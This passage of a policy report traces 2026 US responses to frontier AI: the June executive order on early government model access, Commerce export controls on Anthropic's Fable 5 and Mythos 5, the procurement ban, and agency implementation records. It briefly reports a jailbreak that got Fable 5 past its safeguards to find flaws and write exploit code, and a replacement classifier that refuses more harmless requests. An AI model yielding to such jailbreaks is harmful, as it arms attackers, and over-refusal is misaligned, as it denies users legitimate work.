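Other explanations circulated at the same time. Several chief executives could not come on short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send deputies, so their chief executives would have been missing from the photograph. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". These explanations are compatible, and a president who already disliked the order would have been easy to persuade.

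Semafor reported that NEC officials and staff in the vice president's office were also receptive to the callers. Yet Hassett, the NEC's director, had floated licensing, and Vance had been among the first to worry about Mythos. People within the same office therefore disagreed, and Bessent could not count on Hassett's or Vance's staff even where Hassett or Vance shared his concern.

### The revival and the quiet signature

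A senior White House official told Politico, "This isn't canceled, it's postponed," according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) also reports that Politico's sources saw three camps in the West Wing. One wanted as little regulation as possible, another was more cautious, and a middle group favored roughly what the draft order contained, an early look at new models.

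Trump's supporters were also split. Days before the planned ceremony, former White House strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to require testing of advanced models. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of the president's movement favors AI regulation.

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models would only grow more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday, June 1, Wiles, Bessent and others met at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that industry would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night.

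Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order in private. The White House's page for the order is time-stamped 11:34 a.m. Washington time. Some people in the industry evidently did not know how close the decision was, since they told Axios that negotiations were still going on that morning. Anthropic welcomed the order and said the same day that it had given another 150 organizations access to Mythos, according to Fortune (2026).

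### The draft and the signed order compared

The signed version differs less from the leaked May draft than news reports suggested by calling it "scaled-back" or "narrowed". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full, so anyone can compare the two.

| Provision | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before the same point |
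| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing | The section gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Same wording |
| Tests that define a covered frontier model | Classified, due in 60 days, for cyber capabilities only | Same |
| Who decides which models are covered | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury forms it within 30 days | Same |
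| Commerce's part in designing the review | Consultation with NIST's director | Consultation with the commerce secretary, through NIST's director |
| Defense of federal systems | Tasks due in 30 days | Same |
| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | A priority under existing criminal law | Same |

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds only two notable differences: the shorter window and the commerce secretary's place in the chain. The rest are copy edits, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government" and a corrected paragraph number.

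The 30-day review window in the text ends on the day developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although many reports, including WIRED's, describe it as a period before public release. With a model like Mythos, the government would get access first, then selected companies, and the public might wait much longer or never get the model. Because the text says "up to" 30 days, a developer who offered two days would still be within the framework. *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who described a draft in which companies would share models "at least 90 days" before public release. Either the sources summarized the draft loosely or officials had already softened the text before Sacks called.

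Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for developers who stay out. Those who take part can ask whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model and can help choose the trusted partners. The government must protect participants' trade secrets. The order gives officials no power to delay a release, whatever they find during the 30 days.

The May draft already contained the clause denying that the section authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the NEC's deputy director, had pushed for this language. If so, they won it before May 21, and it cannot explain why Trump accepted the order in June. The clause is also narrower than its defenders made it sound. Sacks said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, in comments that the conservative site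 NewsBusters published in *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. But the clause only stops officials from using this section as their authority, and a later law or order could still go further. The clause was used as reassurance in June, but it had not reassured Sacks in May, when he reasonably warned that voluntary review might become mandatory.

The treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA jointly develop the classified tests and a threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA, an intelligence agency, has the final say over which models meet the threshold, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Officials consult the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the commerce secretary when designing the process, but the order does not list either for consultation on decisions about a model. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still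 Rule*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, interprets Wiles's inclusion as a preference for political over technical expertise. That is a fair reading of the design stage, though even there the order channels her input through the cyber director.

The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm which flaws are real and to keep organizations that search the same software with powerful models from duplicating one another's work and burying maintainers in reports. A technology industry source asked Axios what "substantive expertise" the Treasury had for this, since CISA and NIST normally do such work. CSIS gives two possible explanations for the choice, that protecting banks is important and that Bessent had been especially active in the preceding weeks. If the second is right, Bessent responded first to the alarm and also got the job for his department, while CISA, the agency with the closest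 experience, became one of those to consult.

### How one phone call could stop the order

A president can change course on an executive order before signing it without giving the agencies that worked on it a vote or a hearing. An opponent of a regulation normally has to object in public comments that others can answer, but Sacks only had to reach Trump. Staff who could have replied that the draft already ruled out licensing did not know the conversation was happening.

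Baumgartner and colleagues found low friction in American executive orders, so a president can drop a response to an alarm as easily as start one. Frazier and Rozenshtein fault the administration for having no reliable process to work through disagreements about frontier AI. A deadline for sending objections to the staff would not bind the president, but it would have given Bessent and Cairncross the chance to answer Sacks before the invitations went out.

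Access to the decision was narrow in other ways. The order promises help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but the detailed accounts by Cai and colleagues, Axios and WIRED do not mention anyone from such institutions, independent security researchers or the career staff who test models taking part in the discussions. The accounts name only a few participants in each meeting, so some of these people may have contributed without being reported. Allied governments also had a practical interest. A source told Axios that some people in the industry wondered whether 90 days of exclusive American access would keep companies from giving models to allies for their own safety tests. The shorter window reduces that problem but does not resolve it.

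### Whether the decision was headline-driven

The April dates mostly contradict the idea that headlines drove the decision, because officials knew about Mythos and began acting before much press coverage could have built up. Anthropic was talking to officials before it announced the model, and it briefed CISA and the Commerce Department. Vance and Bessent questioned executives a week before the release. The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement.

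Company briefings are not neutral evidence, however. Anthropic had a product to promote and a quarrel with the Pentagon to end, and as far as the public record shows, officials had little means of checking its claims on April 7. The government's own tests came later. On April 17, an official told the AP that any technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation (*White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The NSA tried Mythos on Microsoft software and was reportedly impressed by its speed (eWeek, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*).

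The most alarming test became public only after the order. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official later told the AP that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly (*Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, SecurityWeek). Neither Warner nor the official said when the test took place. If it was in April or May, Bessent and Wiles may have had much stronger evidence than the public did, which would help explain why they persisted after May 21.

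Britain's AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which found a step up over earlier models at a time when such abilities were already improving quickly. The Decoder reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and, in three of ten attempts, completed a 32-step attack that took over an entire simulated company network, which no model had done before. The network had no active defenders, so the test could not show how Mythos would do against a well-protected company.

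Press coverage mattered more in May, once there was a plan to report. The New York Times wrote on May 4 that the White House was considering a review of new models, and Axios described the draft on May 20, hours before Sacks began to object. Outsiders learned of the plan from the leaks while they could still stop it, though Sacks and the large companies had already heard from the White House directly. Officials were also thinking about future coverage. The Times reported that they wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. Private briefings, more than headlines, started the process, which was later interrupted by private calls.

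### Competing readings of the order

One reading is that the government answered a real threat in a measured way. Most of the text concerns the government's own defenses, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts with those. Skeptics replied that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews their case, including the point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. But if a second company had a comparable model within weeks, the government had less reason to fear Anthropic's in particular and more reason to set up a general procedure. A second comparable model also counts against a pure availability cascade, since the underlying ability had grown whether or not people were talking about it.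 The remedy weakens this reading, because a voluntary review gives no protection against a developer who declines it, and five major developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had testing agreements with CAISI.

CSIS cites that last fact in arguing instead that the accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, kept control of policy. The order mainly extends existing practice to more agencies. The companies had asked for the review window to be cut from 90 days to 14, and it was cut to 30. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, drew the opposite conclusion from the same text. He thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

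CSIS and Cooksey disagree mainly about the baseline. If it is Hassett's idea of licensing, the opponents of regulation won almost everything. If it is having no order, as on the evening of May 21, they lost, because the NSA now decides which models count as dangerous and the government has a standing procedure for asking to see them. They did slightly better than they would have under the May draft. The right baseline depends on how seriously anyone in the White House took licensing, which CSIS itself calls a "brief flirtation".

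Between the cancellation and the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein described policy as "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last". That fits May 21 very well but the following days less well, because Bessent and Wiles revived the order, both sides took part in the June 1 discussion, and the text changed little. Sacks's intervention seems to have delayed the order by twelve days and cut its review window by two-thirds. That is a large effect for one adviser outside the formal process, but the officials who wrote the draft still determined nearly everything else in it.

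Even so, the order was not guaranteed to come back. WIRED's sources said that aides expected Trump to sign some framework eventually but did not know when. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without one, the government would have kept getting access to frontier models through back channels, on terms that officials and companies settled case by case. Dean Ball has called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

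## What leaders can do within days, and how it gets undone

Trump's June 2026 order took eight weeks to be signed and gave agencies until August 1 to set up its voluntary review. But on June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models under export law, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. In February, Trump had banned Anthropic's products from the government with a social media post, and in late June the White House got OpenAI to hold back a model by asking it to.

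### Why some tools are fast

Leaders can act within days if they already have the power to do so, somebody else bears the cost, and one or two signatures are enough. Export-control letters, procurement bans and informal requests all meet these conditions. A regulation takes longer because it normally has to go through public comment, as does a new program because it needs money from Congress.

The choice of tool does not guarantee speed, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, can move quickly, but only when a senior official wants it to. It restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. Yet by mid-July it had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global (2026).

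### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. The government learned of their report.

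At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

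Lawyers call such a document an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a license for something that did not require one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

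The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, from Cyber Security News, reports that violations carry criminal and civil penalties, and that the requirement would last until another letter changed it.

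The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but is-informed letters do not need their approval. The commerce secretary could therefore act without persuading any other department.

A company can challenge such a letter in court, but only on narrow grounds. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to sue agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued partly on those grounds, and Mayer Brown's analysis gives the argument some support. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers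 it learns in training), as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

The controls ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations on an approved list, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". A third letter on June 30 ended the license requirement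 for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists four commitments to the government. The company will give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued existing cooperation. But under the June order, the government could only invite developers to share their models, and the export controls gave Anthropic a strong reason to accept.

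The danger posed by the jailbreak remains disputed. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, shutting down both models worldwide was disproportionate. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the administration told Axios that the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. But when a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was CAISI's job.

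### The ban on buying from Anthropic

The procurement ban began with a contract dispute, not a capability alarm. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million military contract or label the company a supply chain risk, according to Fortune (2026). On February 26, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demand.

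Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology the next day, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for the company to back down. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he posted the order on Truth Social. Agencies that already relied on the products, such as the Defense Department, had six months to phase them out. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). MeriTalk found that some agencies began removing the software while it was still unclear how far the order reached.

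The president can direct agencies under his control, and agencies can generally choose their suppliers. Cutting a company off from private contractors takes more authority, and Hegseth relied on a power that Congress had granted with conditions. Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the designation while the case continued. Lin found that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, according to internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*. She also faulted the government for giving the company no chance to respond and for skipping steps that Congress requires, such as considering less intrusive measures.

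The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic as a supplier. "The Department of War could just stop using Claude," Judge Lin wrote, using the administration's name for the Defense Department (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Lin's order (2026) states that it does not require the department to use the company's products. Quietly declining to renew the contract would have been just as fast and much harder to challenge.

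Then Mythos made Anthropic's products more valuable to the government. By late April, agencies were asking for access to the model, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let them get around the supply-chain designation. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reports that officials invited companies to review possible wording, which could also walk back an OMB directive against using Anthropic in government. One source called the plan a way to "save face and bring em back in". Some Pentagon officials still opposed a settlement. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the lawsuit, but without the latest updates and under older terms that both sides disliked.

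The White House had several reasons to seek an end to its dispute with Anthropic, including the lawsuit and its talks with Amodei, while agencies wanted the model for the same hacking ability that had alarmed officials. Two months later, Lutnick's list of approved users for Mythos 5 included federal agencies, although Trump had said in February that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Between February 27 and June 30, the administration turned against Anthropic and then changed direction three times, moving toward the company, restricting its models and then clearing them.

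### Requests without a legal order

The administration dealt with OpenAI more informally, through a request that no statute required the company to follow. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned a general release but changed the plan at the White House's request, after consulting OSTP and the national cyber director's office, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which summarizes Politico's reporting.

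Because OpenAI agreed voluntarily, it had no order to appeal. It could have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had shown how it might respond to a refusal. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico, as cited by Bove. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary process. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" toward wider availability within weeks.

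The administration's request that AI companies pause research on the mathematics behind encryption attracted more attention in December. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast in this area. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration made the request partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused the work. They had been discussing the issue with the government since the summer.

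On December 2, the NSA publicly urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies. Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards, which led to speculation, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Bitcoin fell sharply and the shares of cybersecurity companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements that followed on December 5 as a coordinated attempt to calm people down.

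In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. But they announced no pause. They argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

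Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Trump and six AI companies signed that accord, another voluntary agreement, in September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced soon after the accord.

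On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The dispute is hard to settle without a published request. The joint statement is consistent with the companies declining a request, with their partly following one by limiting access, or with officials and executives remembering a discussion differently.

### How quickly each measure came and went

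| Case | Trigger | Action | Days to act | Reversal | Days to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic's products | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 26 | Trump's directive, February 27 | 1 | Injunction, March 26; White House works on a way around the ban, late April | 27 to the injunction; about 60 to the White House's work |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release of both models, June 9 | Lutnick's letter, June 12 | 3 | Partial on June 26; full on June 30 | 14; 18 |
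| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | White House request, late June | OpenAI's announcement, June 26 | Less than a week | OpenAI expects wider release within weeks | No end date set |
| Reported request on cryptography research | Private disclosures by AI companies, from the summer | Reported request to pause, exact date secret | Unknown | No formal measure to reverse; no pause announced by December 5 | Not applicable |

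The export-control count starts with the models' release because the date officials learned of Amazon's report is not public, so the government may have acted faster than the count shows. The NSA's speed can't be calculated because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries. Lin's order on the procurement ban was on hold for seven days to give the government time to appeal, so the ban could have lasted a week longer than the table shows.

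### Why fast measures are easy to reverse

Lutnick could end the export controls as easily as he had started them because both steps needed only a letter. No other department had approved the controls, so none had to approve lifting them. Commerce had not published a justification that it would have to contradict, and no agency had hired staff or signed contracts that depended on the restrictions. A regulation gathers such approvals, justifications and commitments while officials write it, and they make it slower both to adopt and to repeal.

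Acting quickly can also weaken the government's case in court. An agency that gives notice, hears objections and considers milder measures builds a record it can show a judge. The government had done little of this before it banned Anthropic, which helped Anthropic win the injunction. But a very short measure may end before a court rules on it. The export controls lasted 18 days, which gave the customer who sued very little time to get a ruling on whether Commerce could regulate remote access to AI. The bureau can therefore use the same legal argument again.

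A measure that is legally easy to end may still last if the people who imposed it want to keep it. Trump could have withdrawn the procurement ban with another post, but in late April the White House was looking for a way around it while the Pentagon defended it in court. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company publicly, and a reversal would have embarrassed them. Informal requests may last for a different reason. They were never formally issued, so nobody can formally repeal them, and a company that isn't sure whether a request still applies may keep complying to be safe.

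### What companies and allies lost

Customers lost Fable 5 without warning, three days after its launch. Companies that build on such models had to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Foreign employees of American AI companies might have needed a license to use their employer's own product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

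Anthropic had filed to go public, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider whether the government might switch off its models again. In the procurement case, the company told the court that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). OpenAI floated giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, to ease tensions with the White House.

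Companies also became more careful about what they said. An adviser to several large AI developers told Politico that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Industry representatives wanted a formal process but worried that pressing for one might bring export controls on their own companies. This caution makes it harder for officials to learn about the downsides of their measures.

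The shutdown took a defensive tool away from allies. Anthropic had most recently given Mythos access to 150 organizations across 15 countries, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Axios reported that the shutdown weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Allies also waited longer than American users to regain access, because the June 26 list covered only organizations in the United States. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to partners abroad. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

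### The case for acting before there was a process

On June 12, the agencies still had seven weeks to set up the process described in the June order, but Fable 5 was already in public use. Supporters of faster intervention say the government has to keep up with the models' growing abilities and stop threats before they materialize. Commerce can lift an unnecessary restriction, but it can't undo the damage if attackers have already used a model to break into a hospital or a bank. Forrest also says the government may be unable to recall a model at all if anyone can download its weights. The risk of irreversible damage is a good argument for a short pause while experts examine a serious report, but a less convincing reason to leave the affected company guessing about the evidence.

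Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed predictable risks, failed to hire the necessary experts and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". His claim that this led to an almost complete moratorium on new releases is overstated, since the publicly known restrictions in June covered only two companies' newest models. His criticism of the government's preparation is stronger. Anthropic said that it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If so, the government had some way to examine the model in advance, but no agreed rule on what results would justify stopping a release or who would decide.

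Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair process set out in law. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but told the House committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. Just Security's analysis suggests that without broader rules, Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off directives.

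The government's claim that it lacked a process also became weaker after August, when the administration finalized the voluntary framework. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or held back several. Some of those decisions may predate August, and a framework for reviewing models does not obviously cover research on encryption. But because the framework is secret too, outsiders cannot tell whether each intervention followed it or was used in place of it.

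## How agencies carry out AI directives and how much gets done

Most presidential directives on AI, unlike an export-control letter to a single company, require many agencies to produce things such as plans, tests or hiring rules, which takes months even when nobody objects. Researchers and government auditors found that agencies completed little of the work required by the AI directives of 2019 and 2020, but far more of that required by President Biden's October 2023 order, which Trump revoked before its last deadlines.

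### One directive from signature to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It called for every agency to have a chief AI officer, who would coordinate the agency's use of AI and manage the risks. On March 28, 2024, OMB issued a memorandum that spelled out the job and gave agencies 60 days to name the officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) tracked the process at 266 agencies, using public records up to October 2024 and anonymous interviews with some of the officers.

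| Step | How long it takes | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| OMB writes guidance for all agencies | Five months in this case; 21 months for a 2019 order | Drafting and public comment |
| The agency's lawyers read the directive | No fixed period | Unclear wording on which agencies and systems it covers |
| The agency names an official | 60 days allowed | The official already has a full-time job |
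| The agency requests money | About 13 months from request to the start of the fiscal year | The directive arrives after the request |
| The agency hires staff | Roughly 100 days for an ordinary federal post | Specialists are scarce, and industry pays more |
| Staff draft internal guidance | A few months, within the 180 days for the plan | Too little expertise and money |
| Other offices clear the draft | Normally up to 90 days when OMB reviews a major regulation | Vacancies and workload |
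| The agency publishes its plan | 180 days allowed | Many smaller agencies publish nothing |
| The agency reports on its AI systems | Every year | Incomplete entries |

Working out what a directive legally requires can be harder than it looks. A 2019 order required plans from "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and left a White House committee to decide which agencies those were. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had never told agencies which of them had to comply. GAO recommended that OSTP send them a list, but OSTP disagreed. The 2024 memorandum was clearer, though it didn't say whether a body such as the Food and Drug Administration needed its own plan or could rely on its parent department's. 173 smaller agencies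 and bureaus relied on their parent departments' plans. The Treasury noted in its plan that federal definitions of AI kept changing.

All 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which covers the largest departments, named a chief AI officer by the 60-day deadline. But 71 of the 80 officers whose names were public already held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Some officers told Wang and colleagues that this was practical, since insiders know the agency's systems and there was little time or money to recruit anyone. Officers at larger agencies saw benefits in making the job full-time, because they also had to answer questions from Congress, auditors and the press. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science.

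Funding takes longer because of the budget calendar. Agencies normally send OMB their requests in September for a fiscal year that begins 13 months later, so OMB had most requests for fiscal year 2025 before Biden signed the order. That may help explain why only 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their budget documents, and only 60 of those listed the activities on a separate line. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. Among other agencies, those that requested money for the new AI officer's operations asked for $270,000 on average, and those that requested staff asked for one to nine people. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

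The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) let agencies hire AI specialists through a faster process. A year after the order, the White House announced that agencies had hired more than 250 AI practitioners. This was a real increase, but it averages less than one hire for each of the 266 agencies. Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, only 12 said they would create or expand a dedicated AI team.

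The new officers then had to draft rules and get colleagues to agree to them. Most plans described an internal board for this, typically with lawyers, privacy officers and technology managers. By October 2024, 25 of the 42 agencies reported developing guidance on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Fourteen had set up safeguards, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Cloud software also needs security authorization through a government-wide program, and several agencies reported that delays there limited their access to AI tools.

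Nineteen of the 24 largest agencies published their plans on time, and the other five followed within weeks. Annual reporting has been less reliable. In 2023, GAO found that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five had supplied complete information for every entry. Two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

The deadline for the plans fell 330 days after Biden signed the order. Trump revoked it 118 days after that.

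### The directives of 2019 and 2020

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made one of the first attempts outside government to count the tasks agencies had completed under AI directives. They examined three earlier directives: Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They listed 45 separate requirements whose deadlines, if any, had passed, and in October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that the responsible agency had done each one. They counted late work as done and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was vague.

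Lawrence and colleagues report in their headline figure that they could verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements, but their detailed tables show 12 of 45, or 27 percent.

| Directive | Requirements | Verified as done | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
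| All three | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The statute has the most legal force of the three, but agencies had the worst record on it, judging by the tasks that researchers could check. Congress set deadlines for four of the statute's six requirements, and agencies missed all four. OMB had to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies could not write the plans that depended on that guidance until OMB finished it. OPM had to create a new job category for AI work by July 2022.

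A closer check of two requirements that applied across government gave similar results. The 2019 order required regulators to write plans describing their powers over AI and any rules they intended to make. OMB's instructions for the plans, due in August 2019, came out in November 2020 and gave agencies until May 2021. Eighteen months after that deadline, only five of the 41 agencies that probably owed a plan had published one. The five plans varied widely. The health department listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and four regulatory actions it was planning, while the Energy Department answered "None" to every question in its plan.

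The 2020 order required agencies to publish lists of their own AI systems. Lawrence and colleagues found no list for 168 of 220 agencies, though many of those may have had nothing to report. Of 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 had published no list. Some lists left out well-known systems. The Department of Homeland Security's list, for example, omitted Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition at airports and borders, which had its own public website.

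Lawrence and colleagues put most of the blame on a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They also considered whether agencies put less effort into orders they expect a new president to drop. Trump signed the 2020 order a month after losing the election, which would have given agencies a reason to wait. Any agencies that did wait guessed wrong, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed both Trump orders among the sources of agencies' current duties in July 2025, six months after Biden's later order was revoked.

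### Biden's order, from ChatGPT to revocation

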